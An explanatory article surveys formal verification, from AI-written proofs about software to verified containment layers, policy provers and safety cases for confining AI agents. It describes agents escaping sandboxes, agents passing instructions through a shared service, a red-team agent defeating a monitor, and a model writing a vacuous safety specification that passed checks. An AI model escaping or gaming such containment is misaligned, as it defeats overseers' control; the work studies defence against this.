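EconoTimes reports that the work took a few weeks. The original seL4 proof took years, although it established a far stronger property than the absence of crashes. Smith and OpenNET put the new project's total at 180 million lines, while Keles gives a billion. The larger figure may include discarded attempts.

Anthropic gives more detail about computation in its account of another project, a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Dozens of Claude agents wrote 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days and produced about six billion tokens, the word fragments a language model writes in. At that rate, roughly 460 tokens per line, 180 million lines would take about 83 billion tokens. This is only a guess at the scale, because proofs about machine code are probably more repetitive than number theory. The researchers gave only occasional high-level instructions, but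 the first attempts failed when the agents lost track of the project. The agents worked well only after the researchers gave them a shared map of which theorems depend on which.

Work left over from those failed attempts makes up about 7% of the finished proof, not counting boilerplate, so the length of an AI-written proof is a poor measure of its strength or of how hard it was to write.

The two projects also differ in how easily an outsider can check what they proved. Fermat's Last Theorem fits on one line, mathematicians agree on what it means, and a separate program confirmed that Claude had proved the theorem as stated in Lean's standard mathematical library. There is no standard statement of what it means for a particular XML parser to be safe, so an outsider has to read the harness, the model and the theorem to find out what was proved.

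### Zellic's proof for an x86 program

A week after Anthropic's announcement, the security firm Zellic and its partner V12 published a Lean proof about a program for x86 processors, the kind used in ordinary PCs. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, believes it is the first published machine-checked proof to follow, from start to finish, an x86 program that contains glibc. The project began in mid-September and combines AI models with expert guidance.

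The x86 instruction set is harder to model than RISC-V, and glibc adds to the difficulty. A simple C program on x86 with glibc executes about ten times as many distinct instructions before reaching its own code as one on RISC-V with musl, partly because glibc chooses between versions of a function to suit the processor. The version of glibc's text-comparison function that the proof had to cover takes 316 instructions with 45 jumps, compared with 14 instructions with 4 jumps for the musl version on RISC-V.

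Leip states that the proof covers only a static program with one thread, like Anthropic's. The proof also assumes that the processor matches the one in the developers' test machine, that the kernel never refuses a request for memory, and that nothing outside interferes with the program. On a different x86 processor, glibc might choose a comparison function that the proof does not cover.

The theorem requires every run that reaches the program's main function to end in a specified way. The program may also crash or get stuck while glibc is starting up, although the theorem limits what it may do in that case, such as what it may print. A program that always crashed during start-up could therefore satisfy the main requirement without ever reaching main. Running the program once on the right processor would easily rule this out.

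Zellic sells security services, and in its announcement it presents formal verification as the way to reduce how much code human experts must review. Theorem also has a commercial interest. VentureBeat reported that it had raised $6 million, and its founder, Jason Gross, co-wrote Anthropic's post. Anthropic sells access to the model that wrote the proofs. These interests are a reason to rely on the theorem statements more than on the announcements, but they don't affect whether a proof checker accepts a proof, and both groups have published material that others can rerun.

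### What Keles accepts and doubts

Keles, writing in November, is "very optimistic" about formal verification and likes the approach of proving theorems about binaries, partly because one processor model can serve programs written in many languages. Keles also credits Anthropic's announcement with stating its limits and trusted base.

The main doubt is about the models of the processor and Linux, which Keles regards as large and in need of further validation. Leip answers that this work only has to be done once, since every later proof can reuse the same models. That is a good reason to check the models thoroughly, but it also means that one mistake in them could undermine all 239 theorems. Such mistakes do occur, since the xv6 proof exposed a bug in the official description of RISC-V.

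Keles also worries that there is now far more "formally verified" software than peer reviewers can check. When verification took years, readers could assume that nobody would spend that time on a trivial property, and other researchers reviewed the result and built on it. Keles guesses that AI has multiplied the amount of such software by a thousand. The concern is reasonable, but it applies less to this result than to most, because outsiders already know what an OSS-Fuzz test looks for and can read the harnesses.

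The third doubt concerns the kind of software. A database has a fairly clear definition of correct behaviour, but a user interface doesn't, and Keles sees no hope of verifying a whole user interface. The libraries in Anthropic's project are like databases in this respect.

### The result in one paragraph

Claude proved that 239 fuzz tests from 123 open-source libraries, some of which needed repairs first, exit normally when compiled for RISC-V and run on any input under 64 MB, with no crash, memory error or failed assertion. Rocq checked each proof. The proofs assume a single thread, a fixed amount of memory, and a processor and Linux system that behave as modelled. Within those limits, they are far stronger evidence about these programs than any fuzzing campaign could provide. For the x86 and Arm versions that most people use, they are a good reason to expect fewer memory faults, but they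 don't prove that there are none. They give no assurance about functions that the tests never call, and they show that a library's output is correct or its secrets stay private only as far as the particular harness checks for it.

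## Proofs about the software that confines AI agents

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that carries out its requests. For example, the model outputs text requesting a file, and the software interprets the text, reads the file and returns the contents. Nobody can yet prove what a large language model will request. But the software that handles the requests is conventional, so one can try to prove that it blocks certain requests whatever the model outputs.

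Moon and Varshney (2026), in *Containment Verification*, compare such a proof to an engineer's fail-safe. A reactor's control rods drop by gravity if the control system fails, and a relief valve opens at a set pressure whatever made the pressure rise. Neither depends on the rest of the plant working. Moon and Varshney want a guarantee that holds even if the AI's training has gone wrong.

### The AI as an unknown value

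Moon and Varshney treat the AI's choice of action as the harness for Euclid's method treated x and y, which stood for any 64-bit numbers. In Dafny, they declare a method that returns a value of the type `Action` and give it no body, so the verifier has to allow for every value of that type. This is the same as the "havoc" step in loop encodings.

A much simplified containment layer might look like this:

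```
handle(action):
    if action is Read(path) and path is in the workspace:
        read the file
    else if action is CallTool(name) and name is on the allowlist:
        call the tool
    else:
        do nothing
```

The verifier can check each case without knowing how the AI chose its action. A `Read` is allowed if its path is in the workspace; otherwise, nothing happens. A more capable AI may choose its actions more cleverly, but it can't return a value outside the type, so the proof stays valid when a developer switches to a stronger model.

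The method works only for properties that can be stated in terms of actions, their arguments, their effects and the system's state. For example, it can handle a ban on payments to unlisted accounts but not a ban on lying, because lying depends on what the AI's words mean.

### The theorem

Moon and Varshney describe the containment layer twice, as an abstract machine M and as a concrete machine I that is closer to working code. Each machine starts in a state s, receives an action a, emits an event e and moves to a new state s′. A policy Π(s, a, e, s′) determines whether that step is acceptable. When the layer rejects an action, the event is "no effect", so the policy governs what the layer does as well as what it records.

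The proof has to establish four things:

- M obeys its policy at every step, for every sequence of actions.
- The two machines start in matching states.
- If I can take a step from a state that matches one of M's, then M can take a step with the same action, emit a matching event and end in a matching state.
- For each such pair of steps, if M's step obeys M's policy, then I's step obeys I's policy.

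It follows that

$$\forall a_0, a_1, a_2, \dots \in \mathcal{A}: \quad \Pi_I(s_i, a_i, e_i, s_{i+1}) \ \text{ holds at every step } i,$$

where 𝒜 is the set of all actions and the states and events are those of any run of I on those actions. The argument is an induction. Take any run of I. The starting states match, and for each step of I there is a matching step of M with the same action, so we can build a run of M that uses exactly the AI's actions. M obeys its policy on every sequence of actions, including this one, and the last condition carries the result over to I. The AI enters the argument only as a list of actions, so its reasons for choosing them make no difference. Dafny checked this argument as well as the proofs about particular software.

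The policy applies to one step at a time, so it can't express noninterference, which compares two runs. The model also leaves out timing and other side channels. The theorem therefore proves limits on what the agent can do, but gives no general guarantee about what an observer could learn from the permitted events.

### Effect exclusivity

The theorem is about events in a model. It applies to a deployed agent only if everything the agent can do to the outside world passes through the verified interface and appears in the model as an event. Moon and Varshney call this condition effect exclusivity.

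Moon and Varshney assume, but don't prove, that the agent can act only through the interface. This assumption fails if the agent can call Python functions directly, or if its process has access to files or the network that the interface doesn't control. The theorem also doesn't cover faults in the Python runtime, the kernel or the hardware. They therefore recommend running the verified layer inside a sandbox, which confines the whole process at a lower level of the system.

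They also rank safety methods by the strongest guarantee each can give. Containment verification is "universal", while sandboxing is only "empirical", the lowest of three levels, because it relies on testing and audits. The "universal" label fits the theorem but overstates the guarantee for a deployed system, which often depends on a sandbox to keep the agent from acting outside the interface. The proof removes one source of error but does not show that the agent has no other way to act.

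### The trial on PocketFlow

PocketFlow is a framework for building agents in about 100 lines of code. A developer arranges an agent's work as a graph, and a loop runs each node and uses the action it returns to select the next one. Larger frameworks such as LangChain contain a similar loop.

The verified loop accepts four kinds of action. Its policy permits a read only inside a chosen workspace folder, a tool call only if the tool is on an allowlist, and another step only while the agent is within its step limit. Unlike a model checker's bounds, this limit is enforced by the software, so no run can continue past it.

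Language models wrote the specification and the proofs from PocketFlow's source code, Dafny checked them, and Dafny's compiler turned the verified loop into Python. The theorem is therefore about a new version of the loop and doesn't protect someone who installs the original PocketFlow. No proof covers the compiler, so Moon and Varshney tested its output by giving the compiled program a mix of permitted and forbidden actions. The program recorded only permitted events.

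A parser also turns the model's raw text into an action. The proof does not cover the parser, but the theorem covers every possible action, so the layer still applies the policy if the parser misreads the text and supplies the wrong action.

The trial used two workflows, one that reads files and one that looks up documents before answering. Moon and Varshney ran each in two ways, and each of the four runs used 1.6 to 3.4 million tokens. Dafny took 1.2 to 2.5 seconds per path through a graph and accepted every final proof. The method is evidently practical for a tiny framework, but Moon and Varshney haven't yet tried it on LangChain or on an interface with dozens of action types.

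### A safety condition about an empty list

In one of the two ways of running each workflow, a language model saw only the interface and a template when it wrote the safety property, so it couldn't just describe what the code already did. In the other, it also saw the code.

Each specification then had to pass three checks. Dafny had to parse and type-check it within 30 seconds. The proof had to fail after the pipeline removed its main content, and also after a language model put a plausible mistake in it.

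The template contained a list called `tool_calls` and an allowlist called `allowed_tools`. The document workflow has a different pair: it adds each document it reads to `docs_read` and checks it against `allowed_docs`. Without access to the code, the model treated reading a document as a tool call. The resulting property was meaningful, although its names were misleading. The model that could see the code recognised that the template didn't fit, and left `tool_calls` unchanged at every step. The safety condition was then

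$$\forall t \in \text{tool\_calls}: \; t \in \text{allowed\_tools},$$

which is true because the list is always empty. No part of the proved condition restricted which documents the agent could read.

This specification passed all three gates, and Dafny verified it as quickly as the others. The gates tested the part of the proof that keeps the two machines' records consistent, for instance by requiring the history to be as long as the number of steps taken, but not whether each safety condition applied to anything. A vacuity check on this condition would have exposed the problem, and Moon and Varshney propose adding such a check.

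They deserve credit for publishing the failure, which is a useful warning about automation. The language model wrote the emptier specification when it had more information, and someone who saw only four successful runs would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

### What a shell does to the guarantee

If a developer adds a `Run(command)` action, which passes text to a shell (the program that executes typed commands), Dafny can still prove that the layer emits only permitted events. But "the shell ran a command" is now a permitted event, and a command can do anything its process has the right to do. The rule about reads still applies to `Read` actions, but a command can read files without using one. Moon and Varshney write that a general shell "collapses the guarantee onto the primitive", meaning that the agent is only as confined as the shell.

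This restriction is serious because many coding agents work mainly through a shell. The developer can remove the shell, but the agent will be less useful. Otherwise, the assurance has to come from the rules that confine the shell or from working out what each command does.

### Solver checks of permission policies

OpenShell, NVIDIA's sandbox, confines AI agents according to a written policy. NVIDIA says a supervisor outside the agent's workload checks outbound requests against the policy. For some kinds of traffic, the supervisor can let an agent read from a web service but not write to it. The supervisor also holds the real credentials for outside services and inserts them only after a request passes the checks.

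A separate tool, the policy prover, examines the policy itself. A policy combines rules about the network, folders and processes. *Policy Prover*, a third-party guide, explains that people find it hard to keep all the interactions between these rules in mind. For example, a broad range of ports can make an allowlist more permissive than its author intended. The prover translates the policy into constraints and uses the Z3 solver to check whether any concrete values satisfy a dangerous property.

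In September 2026, Watson (2026), in *What we have learned applying formal methods to control AI agents*, presented the prover as a way to reason about permission changes in agents that run for a long time. The basic question about such a change is whether the new policy allows anything that the old one doesn't. If Old(r) and New(r) mean that each policy allows a request r, the solver looks for a request that satisfies

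$$\text{New}(r) \wedge \neg\,\text{Old}(r).$$

Suppose the old policy lets an agent read pages from any of a company's servers, and the new one lets it read only from the documentation server. The new policy allows no request that the old one denied, so the solver returns "unsatisfiable". If the new policy also lets the agent send data to the documentation server, the solver returns one such request as an example, and a person can decide whether to allow it.

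Watson names earlier proofs at Amazon Web Services as forerunners of this work. They covered policies for virtual servers, access permissions and file storage, where a typical concern is whether a stranger could read a company's files. Access rules suit solvers well because they contain no loops, so no one has to choose a loop limit and one query can cover every request.

OpenShell is moving closer to Amazon's approach. In November, Raman announced in *Cedar as the policy language in OpenShell* (2026) that the project is adopting Cedar, a policy language Amazon developed. One reason is that comparing Cedar policies is decidable, meaning an algorithm can always determine whether one policy allows more than another.

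In August, Google released a similar Z3-based tool for policies written in its Common Expression Language. Google's *Securing the agentic era* (2026) addresses policies that AI agents write. An agent may fit a policy to the existing tests, and the policy may then fail on real inputs the tests don't include.

A containment query checks only that a new policy allows no more than the old one, so both can be too permissive. It also analyzes the policy rather than the supervisor's code, so the result is useful only if that code interprets each rule as the formula does. Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Tether* that the checks for both OpenShell and Cedar evaluate actions individually. Uploading a report may be harmless until someone copies confidential data into it, so a monitor has to track earlier events to distinguish a harmless upload from a leak.

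### Tether: proofs about inferred actions

Sistla and colleagues at Google DeepMind, Google and two American universities published Tether in November 2026. Tether lets the agent keep its shell. It runs each command on a disposable layer over the real files, records the command's calls to the operating system, and holds its network requests at a proxy. From these records it infers a series of abstract actions of 11 kinds, such as `read`, `copy` and `uploadNet`. If the policy allows every action, Tether makes the file changes permanent and forwards the requests. Otherwise it discards both.

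The policy can refer to labels on files. In the paper's example, a company's inventory is labelled Sensitive and a status report Public. The agent uploads the report, copies the inventory into it, and then tries to upload the report again. The two upload commands are identical, but Tether allows the first and blocks the second, because copying the inventory made the report Sensitive.

Write σ(r) for the label on file r, and T for the label on everything the agent has read so far. The symbol ⊔ combines two labels into one that is at least as strict as both. Leaving aside the labels on folders, three of the rules are:

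$$\begin{aligned}
\text{read } r: &\quad T \leftarrow T \sqcup \sigma(r) \\
\text{write } r: &\quad \sigma(r) \leftarrow \sigma(r) \sqcup T \\
\text{copy } s \text{ to } d: &\quad \sigma(d) \leftarrow \sigma(s)
\end{aligned}$$

The label follows the data through any number of copies, so the policy needs no limit on how many it tracks.

Sistla and colleagues proved two groups of results in Lean. The first concerns the policy language. Adding a permissive rule can't cancel another rule's denial, for instance, and an action that Tether denies leaves all the labels unchanged. The second group consists of seven invariants of the 24-rule policy in their experiments. One is that data labelled Secret never reaches an outside host. With S₀ as the initial state and exec(S₀, ā) as the state after a sequence of actions ā under the policy, the general form is

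$$\forall \bar{a}: \; \neg\,\text{bad}(\text{exec}(S_0, \bar{a})).$$

The proofs use induction on the sequence, so they hold for sequences of any length. A language model writes each proof, and Lean checks it. Lean also runs the policy from the same definition that the proofs use. This removes one translation between the policy that is proved and the policy that runs, but Lean's compiler and runtime must still be trusted.

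All these theorems start from the abstract actions, and nobody has proved that Tether infers the right ones from a real command. Tether is designed to over-approximate data flow for safety. If a script reads one file and then writes another, Tether treats data as having moved between them, even if the two are unrelated. This gives a sound result only if Tether's records contain every relevant event.

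Testing has to provide the evidence for that step. The researchers generated random plans of file operations, for which they knew the correct abstract actions, and carried out each plan with randomly chosen commands. They then compared the policy's decisions on the known actions with its decisions on the inferred ones. They also instructed an AI agent to try to defeat the monitor in ten tasks. The agent's success rate fell from 40% to zero over three versions of Tether as the researchers repaired the gaps it exposed. Another language model screened out commands that Tether isn't meant to handle, so the zero applies only to commands within Tether's scope.

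The main experiment replayed recorded agent runs from two benchmarks of system administration and software engineering. Tether blocked all 344 runs that contained an attack and wrongly blocked 74 of 1,590 harmless ones (4.7%). Claude Code's Auto Mode, in which a language model reviews each command, caught 91.6% of the attacks and wrongly blocked 9.7% of the harmless runs.

These figures cover only runs whose every action Tether can capture and model. The researchers report that 28.2% of the runs in one benchmark and 22.1% in the other require understanding content, such as whether a permitted edit to a program is malicious. No formal monitor can do this, but a language model might, so the comparison leaves out the cases where Auto Mode has the advantage. Other runs involve databases or background processes, which Tether can block outright but doesn't yet track internally.

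The team also refined the policy by running it on benchmark traces, which probably makes the measured false-alarm rate of 4.7% lower than it would be on new tasks. Even 4.7% is high if attacks are rare. If one run in a thousand were an attack, Tether would block about 47 harmless runs for every attack it stopped.

Finally, someone has to assign the initial labels. If a file containing a password is initially labeled Public, the theorems still hold but don't protect the password. Tether also checks one run at a time, so, like the PocketFlow theorem, it can't guarantee noninterference.

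### A proposal for agent skills

An agent skill is a package of written instructions, often with scripts, that tells an agent how to do a job. Its manifest lists the capabilities it needs, such as reading files or contacting the network. Metere (2026), in *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills*, proposes a way to prove that a skill uses no capabilities beyond those listed. In Metere's design, the software asks for human approval less often when a skill has a higher level of verification.

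The proposal treats the scripts and the language model separately, and has three layers:

- A static analysis reads each script without running it and computes the largest set of effects it could have. It works with summaries, so a file path becomes a pattern that covers many paths.
- A type system rejects any tool call that needs a capability missing from the manifest.
- A bounded model checker searches sequences of tool calls for a violation. With up to 10 declared capabilities, one extra symbol for everything else, and up to 8 calls, there are at most 11⁸, or about 214 million, sequences.

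A skill's developer would ship the evidence with the skill, and the software that runs the skill would recheck the evidence at start-up. The user then wouldn't have to trust whoever produced the evidence, as with a solver's certificate.

Metere defines capability containment as

$$\Pi_C(\tau) \subseteq D,$$

where D is the set of declared capabilities and Π_C(τ) is the set of all capabilities that appear in the record τ of a session. The record includes requests that the software refused. Read literally, the definition is therefore too strict, because a model could violate it just by asking for something and being turned down. Moon and Varshney avoid this by treating a refusal as an event with no effect.

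Metere concludes that the layers together cover the whole threat model except for the AI model's freedom to refuse to act. This conclusion rests on large assumptions. The software must intercept every tool call before it takes effect, which is close to effect exclusivity, and the script analysis must be sound. Metere expects existing tools to compute the effects of scripts in mainstream languages, but Sistla and colleagues built Tether partly because the effects of a Python script or shell command are difficult to predict without running it. A sound analyser can always report that a script might do anything, but the skill then fails the check. The limit of 8 calls also needs a justification for each deployment, since a session can be much longer. Metere ties the limit to how many calls the software holds in a buffer.

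The methods are implemented as open-source JavaScript modules with 53 unit tests and a demonstration on a sample skill. That is much less evidence than Tether's 1,934 replayed runs provide.

### Where each proof stops

| | Proved | Only tested | Trusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| PocketFlow loop | Every modelled event obeys the policy, for any sequence of actions | The compiled Python program | Effect exclusivity, the wording of the policy, Dafny and its compiler |
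| OpenShell policy prover | The answer to a question about what a policy allows | The supervisor, so far as its developers test it | The translation into formulas, Z3, the supervisor |
| Tether | Properties of the policy language; seven invariants for action sequences of any length | The inference of actions from real commands | The kernel, recording tools, file layer, proxy, initial labels and Lean |
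| Agent skills | Declared capabilities cover the scripts' effects and permitted calls, if the analysis is sound | The software that implements the checks | Interception of every tool call, the models of the scripting languages |

PocketFlow's theorem requires very little interpretation of the agent's behavior because the agent can take only four kinds of action. Tether accepts almost any command, so it has to interpret each one, and that step has been tested but not proved correct. Widening an agent's interface therefore makes the agent more useful, but more of the security argument then depends on tests instead of the theorem.

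## How much weight a proof can bear in a case that an AI is contained

An argument that an agent is contained usually combines theorems, test results and assumptions, and somebody has to check that they fit together. Engineers do this with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In 2025, for example, Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind produced one about scheming, in which an AI covertly pursues goals of its own.

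### One proof and five other claims

Suppose a company lets an agent read its internal documents and answer questions from staff. A gateway program handles the agent's requests to other computers, and an engineer has proved that the gateway never forwards a request to an address missing from an approved list. The company wants to conclude that the agent can't send internal documents to outsiders. To get from the theorem to that conclusion, the safety case needs five more claims:

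- Everything the agent can do outside its own machine passes through the gateway, the condition that Moon and Varshney call effect exclusivity.
- No approved address gives outsiders a way to receive documents.
- The gateway now running is the one in the proof.
- The operating system and hardware behave as the proof's model does, and nothing leaks by a route that the model leaves out, such as timing.
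- Staff don't weaken the arrangement, for instance by approving an extra address to finish an urgent job.

If T is the theorem, A₁ to A₅ are these claims and C is the conclusion, the argument has the form

$$T \wedge A_1 \wedge A_2 \wedge A_3 \wedge A_4 \wedge A_5 \;\Rightarrow\; C.$$

The proof establishes theorem T about the gateway but provides no evidence for the other claims in the containment case. Someone can check that the right gateway is running by comparing the installed file with the verified one. Assessing whether staff will follow the rules depends on access records, training and judgement. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists formal verification as evidence for deductive steps and expert judgement as a separate kind of evidence for use where data and models are incomplete. It also raises the question of whether the verified model corresponds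 to the system as built, which a proof checker can't determine.

The same claims come up again whenever somebody reuses a verified component. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) describes a trial in which a team of four played RobotCorp, a fictional robot maker that uses another company's AI, and examined whether it could build on Google DeepMind's safety case. In ordinary safety engineering, the buyer of a component still has to write a case for the whole application, and can add protections to make up for weaknesses in the supplier's case. A verified gateway is one such component, and the buyer has to make sure that its assumptions hold.

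### Multiplying the assumptions

Suppose reviewers decide that each of the five claims is 99% likely to be true, and that the claims are independent. The chance that all five are true is then

$$0.99^5 \approx 0.951,$$

or about 95%. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, use the same arithmetic for a model of the world that may go wrong as time passes. If the chance of error is at most ε at each of n steps, a policy proved safe in the model is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an error chance of one in a thousand per step, a proof about 1,000 steps supports a confidence of only 37%.

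If each of the five claims has a 1% chance of failing, the chance that all five hold is between 95% and 99%, whether or not the failures are independent. It is lowest, at 1 − 5 × 0.01 = 95%, when no two claims ever fail together, and highest, at 99%, when they always fail together.

The number of claims matters much more. If fifty independent claims are each 99% likely to be true, the chance that all of them are true is only about 60%. But the number depends partly on how the claims are worded. "The operating system and hardware behave as modelled" counts as one claim here, although it covers thousands of separate facts. A reviewer could therefore raise the final figure by merging claims, without making anyone safer.

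A claim can also be false without any document leaving the company, so if the five estimates are right, 95% is a cautious figure for the conclusion. The estimates themselves are much harder to defend.

### An agent that looks for the exception

The safety case requires that no attempt to get round the gateway would succeed. Somebody might give that claim 99% because 299 random attempts had all failed, but those failures are good evidence for a weaker claim, that fewer than 1% of attempts would succeed. If at least 1% would, all 299 would fail less than 5% of the time, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is about 0.0495.

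Suppose one request in a million triggers a fault that lets data out. The 299 tests would almost certainly miss it. An ordinary program that makes 1,000 varied requests a day would trigger the fault about once in three years, and probably wouldn't send anything sensitive when it did. A capable agent with a reason to get out chooses its requests deliberately. It may read the documentation, infer where the fault is likely to be, and try that first.

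The chance of an escape is roughly the chance that a gap exists multiplied by the chance that something gets through it. With the 95% figure, the chance of a gap is 5%. If escapes happen only by accident, and one gap in a hundred leads to one, the chance of an escape is one in 2,000. If the agent finds and uses any gap that exists, the chance is one in 20, even though the proof and the five estimates are the same.

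An attacker who knows that a proof covers the gateway's rules will spend little time on them and will look instead for faults in whatever the proof assumes. Estimates of how often those assumptions fail will be too low if they are based on a time when attackers had easier targets. *Funding Formal Methods for the Cyberpocalypse* holds that offence is "logically and structurally easier than defense" and adds that many industries are slow to repair software, for reasons ranging from regulation to the cost of downtime. A claim about the operating system that is true when reviewers sign the safety case can become false a month later if somebody publishes a new fault.

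Another weakness of testing, Dalrymple and colleagues point out, is that it can hardly rule out an AI that behaves well because it has noticed features found only in test environments. The gateway theorem avoids this problem because it covers every request. But the problem still applies to the theorem's assumptions if the evidence for them comes from watching the same agent in trials.

### Failures that happen together

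Correlation between failures matters when one barrier is supposed to catch what another lets through. Dalrymple and colleagues give the standard calculation: if two redundant components fail independently, each at most once in n times, both fail together at most once in n² times. Suppose the company adds a network filter behind its gateway, and each has a 1% chance of failing. If they fail independently, both fail together once in 10,000 times.

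But the gateway and the filter may run on the same operating system. If half of each barrier's chance of failing comes from an operating system fault that opens both, they fail together about once in 200 times, fifty times as often as if their failures were independent. Two barriers can also share less obvious sources of failure, such as an administrator's password or, if one language model wrote both specifications, the same misreading of a requirement.

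Correlation also changes the risk across many sites. Suppose that 20 companies each rely on five such assumptions. If their gaps are unrelated, the chance that all 20 sites are sound is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%, so an agent that could probe them all would probably find a way out of at least one. If all 20 use the same product with the same gaps, there is a 5% chance that every site has a gap, and otherwise all are sound. On average, about one site has a gap in either case, but a regulator worried about a catastrophe should find the second case worse.

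In 2026 AI agents escaped from unverified sandboxes and virtual machines, and Moody (2026) counted three major incidents by early September. These escapes are evidence that the agents in use today search for exceptions, but they are not evidence against proofs, since the sandboxes had none. Schneier (2026), in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, endorsed a security researcher's verdict that an ordinary virtual machine has "too much attack surface" to contain an agent skilled in hacking.

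At the end of that month, the cryptographer Matthew Green, who had earlier explained how WPA2 could fail despite its proofs, published *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (2026). He describes the post as mostly an attempt to referee other people's arguments, but its observation about agents in separately isolated sandboxes, which Willison (2026) quotes, is directly relevant to independence. The agents left instructions for one another in a service they shared, and those instructions changed what other agents did. Green worries that personal agents connected by email, chat and shared documents create the same conditions, and that a malicious instruction could spread among them like a computer worm.

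A proof about each sandbox alone wouldn't have ruled this out, because each agent was using a service its sandbox permitted. The company in the example has the same problem if two of its agents can write to a shared document store. A rule about single agents doesn't cover what they can do together, so the safety case has to address the whole group.

Green is also scathing about the human response. Staff at OpenAI saw a warning sign in late May and didn't act until early July. Many safety cases include a claim that somebody will notice trouble and intervene, which requires evidence that people will act on an alarm as well as evidence that the alarm works.

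### Guarantees about the world

The gateway theorem relates a program's inputs to its outputs. Dalrymple and colleagues want guarantees that also cover an AI's effects on people and things. Their proposal, guaranteed safe AI, has three parts. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world. A *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* then proves that the AI meets the specification relative to the world model, or bounds the probability that it does not. Developers of the most dangerous systems would be responsible for providing this guarantee.

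Part of their argument is that testing isn't good enough. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got round its safeguards within a day of release. They also point out that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that a deeper theory of structures later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

They don't expect one perfect model of everything. Their scale for world models runs from having no model, with all assumptions left implicit in the training data, up to specifications that hold in every possible world. One system can mix levels, with strict models of its sensors and looser ones of society. Where people are too complicated to predict, the model can allow each person a set of behaviours, and the specification must then hold for all of them. Moon and Varshney treat the AI's choice of action the same way. Applied to people, the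 method is safe but restrictive, because few answers can be proved harmless if users may do almost anything with them.

Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety* that such guarantees are out of reach for the threats that matter most. Proofs are about symbols, and a physical machine matches its symbolic description only approximately. Dickson's best example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used a verification tool to show that the landing software was free of certain internal faults, but nobody proved that the rover would land. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes roughly 20% of the risk to software, so perfect software would still leave a failure rate of about 40%.

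Biological and social harms are even harder to rule out by proof. Dickson argues that proving a new virus harmless would require simulating its effects on a human body over years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in a single simple cell, and a body has about 36 trillion cells. Misinformation depends on who repeats a statement and where, and even a genuine photograph can mislead when shown out of context. Dickson also asks how a buyer could know that the machine in front of them is the one covered by the proof. Checking this would require continuous inspection of hardware and code, which AI companies are unlikely to allow and which creates its own security risks.

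Several of the answers to Dickson are good. One reader objected that Dickson attacks a much harder task than the one proposed. Proving that a DNA synthesiser will refuse to make certain listed pathogens doesn't require simulating a body. Steve Omohundro, who co-wrote the 2024 proposal, replied in the discussion of Dickson's post that engineers don't need to verify arbitrary systems, because they can design systems to be verifiable. His main aim, which is narrower than proving that an AI is good, is to build infrastructure that a specified class of attackers provably can't break, for example to extract a cryptographic key.

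Other readers were not persuaded. One accepted that a programmer can prove a C program free of buffer overflows, but asked how to prove that the program will never trigger an unknown bug in someone else's database server through a series of innocent-looking requests. The proof would have to cover the code of every system that the program might contact. Another disputed Omohundro's claim that the known laws of physics provide a sufficient foundation. This reader argued that, in practice, engineers get from basic physics to real materials by choosing approximations case by case and using a great deal of experimental data.

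Dalrymple and colleagues respond to the objection that the world is too complex to model. They say that a world model can include its own uncertainty, and that every strategy for safe AI depends on beliefs about the world, which a model at least makes explicit. That is right, but it also applies to a safety case that contains no proof. They argue less convincingly that if an AI can reliably carry out complicated and dangerous plans, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. An attacker needs to predict only one course of events, so its success wouldn't show that a model can cover all of them, as a guarantee requires.

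Dickson and the advocates disagree less than the titles suggest. Dickson takes the advocates to be promising a failure rate of zero, but the 2024 definition also accepts a bound on probability, which is closer to the estimates that Dickson considers reasonable. Dickson also expected AI to help much more with proving than with modelling, and expected no major help against serious threats before superintelligence. The proofs about 123 libraries show how quickly proving has advanced, but they concern software faults and do not affect the dispute about viruses and misinformation.

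Most of Dickson's points about complexity do not apply to containment, because "no request leaves for an unlisted address" can be stated without defining harm or modelling a human being. The point about identifying the machine still applies in full. The database example also applies once the approved list includes a service that somebody else runs. The agent's requests may then obey the rule and still do damage there, and no theorem about the gateway can exclude that.

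A company can sometimes replace a doubtful assumption with a physical barrier. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes data centers that protect AI models from theft by hostile states. Formal methods are one layer of the design, alongside strict partitioning and data diodes, which are links that carry data in only one direction. Inspecting a one-way link is easier than showing that a large program never sends anything back. But an agent that answers questions needs an outgoing channel for its answers, so a diode can remove only some of the channels.

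### What a containment claim should state

Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo (2026), in *AI Sandboxes*, give a form for claims based on trials in a sandbox, which also suits claims that combine trials with a proof. A complete claim names the sandbox, the system inside it, the property observed, the tests that somebody actually ran, the means of measuring and intervening, and the remaining uncertainty. It keeps what happened in the sandbox apart from the conclusion about deployment, and allows the second only as far as the stated assumptions justify it. For the company's agent, such a claim might run:

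*In a copy of the company's network, with the production gateway, the agent sent no marked document to an outside address during 2,000 office tasks and 300 attempts by testers to make it do so. The logs recorded all network traffic, but nobody measured timing. This supports use with the same gateway, the same approved addresses and the same AI model.*

Singh and colleagues list six kinds of assumption that can come between the trial and the deployment. Applied to this agent, they become:

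- **Fidelity:** the copy behaves like the real network in the respects that matter.
- **Coverage:** the tasks and attacks include the situations of concern.
- **Observability:** the logs would have shown a leak if there had been one.
- **Containment:** a failure during the trial itself could do only limited harm.
- **Transfer:** results from the copy carry over to the company's offices.
- **Governance:** somebody with authority reviews the evidence and can refuse.

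A proof helps most with coverage. Where testing covers 300 attempts to reach an unlisted address through the gateway, a proof covers every possible attempt, which no number of trials could do. It contributes little to the other five. For example, if the logs miss a type of traffic, the theorem about the gateway still holds, but the company won't notice a leak by another route.

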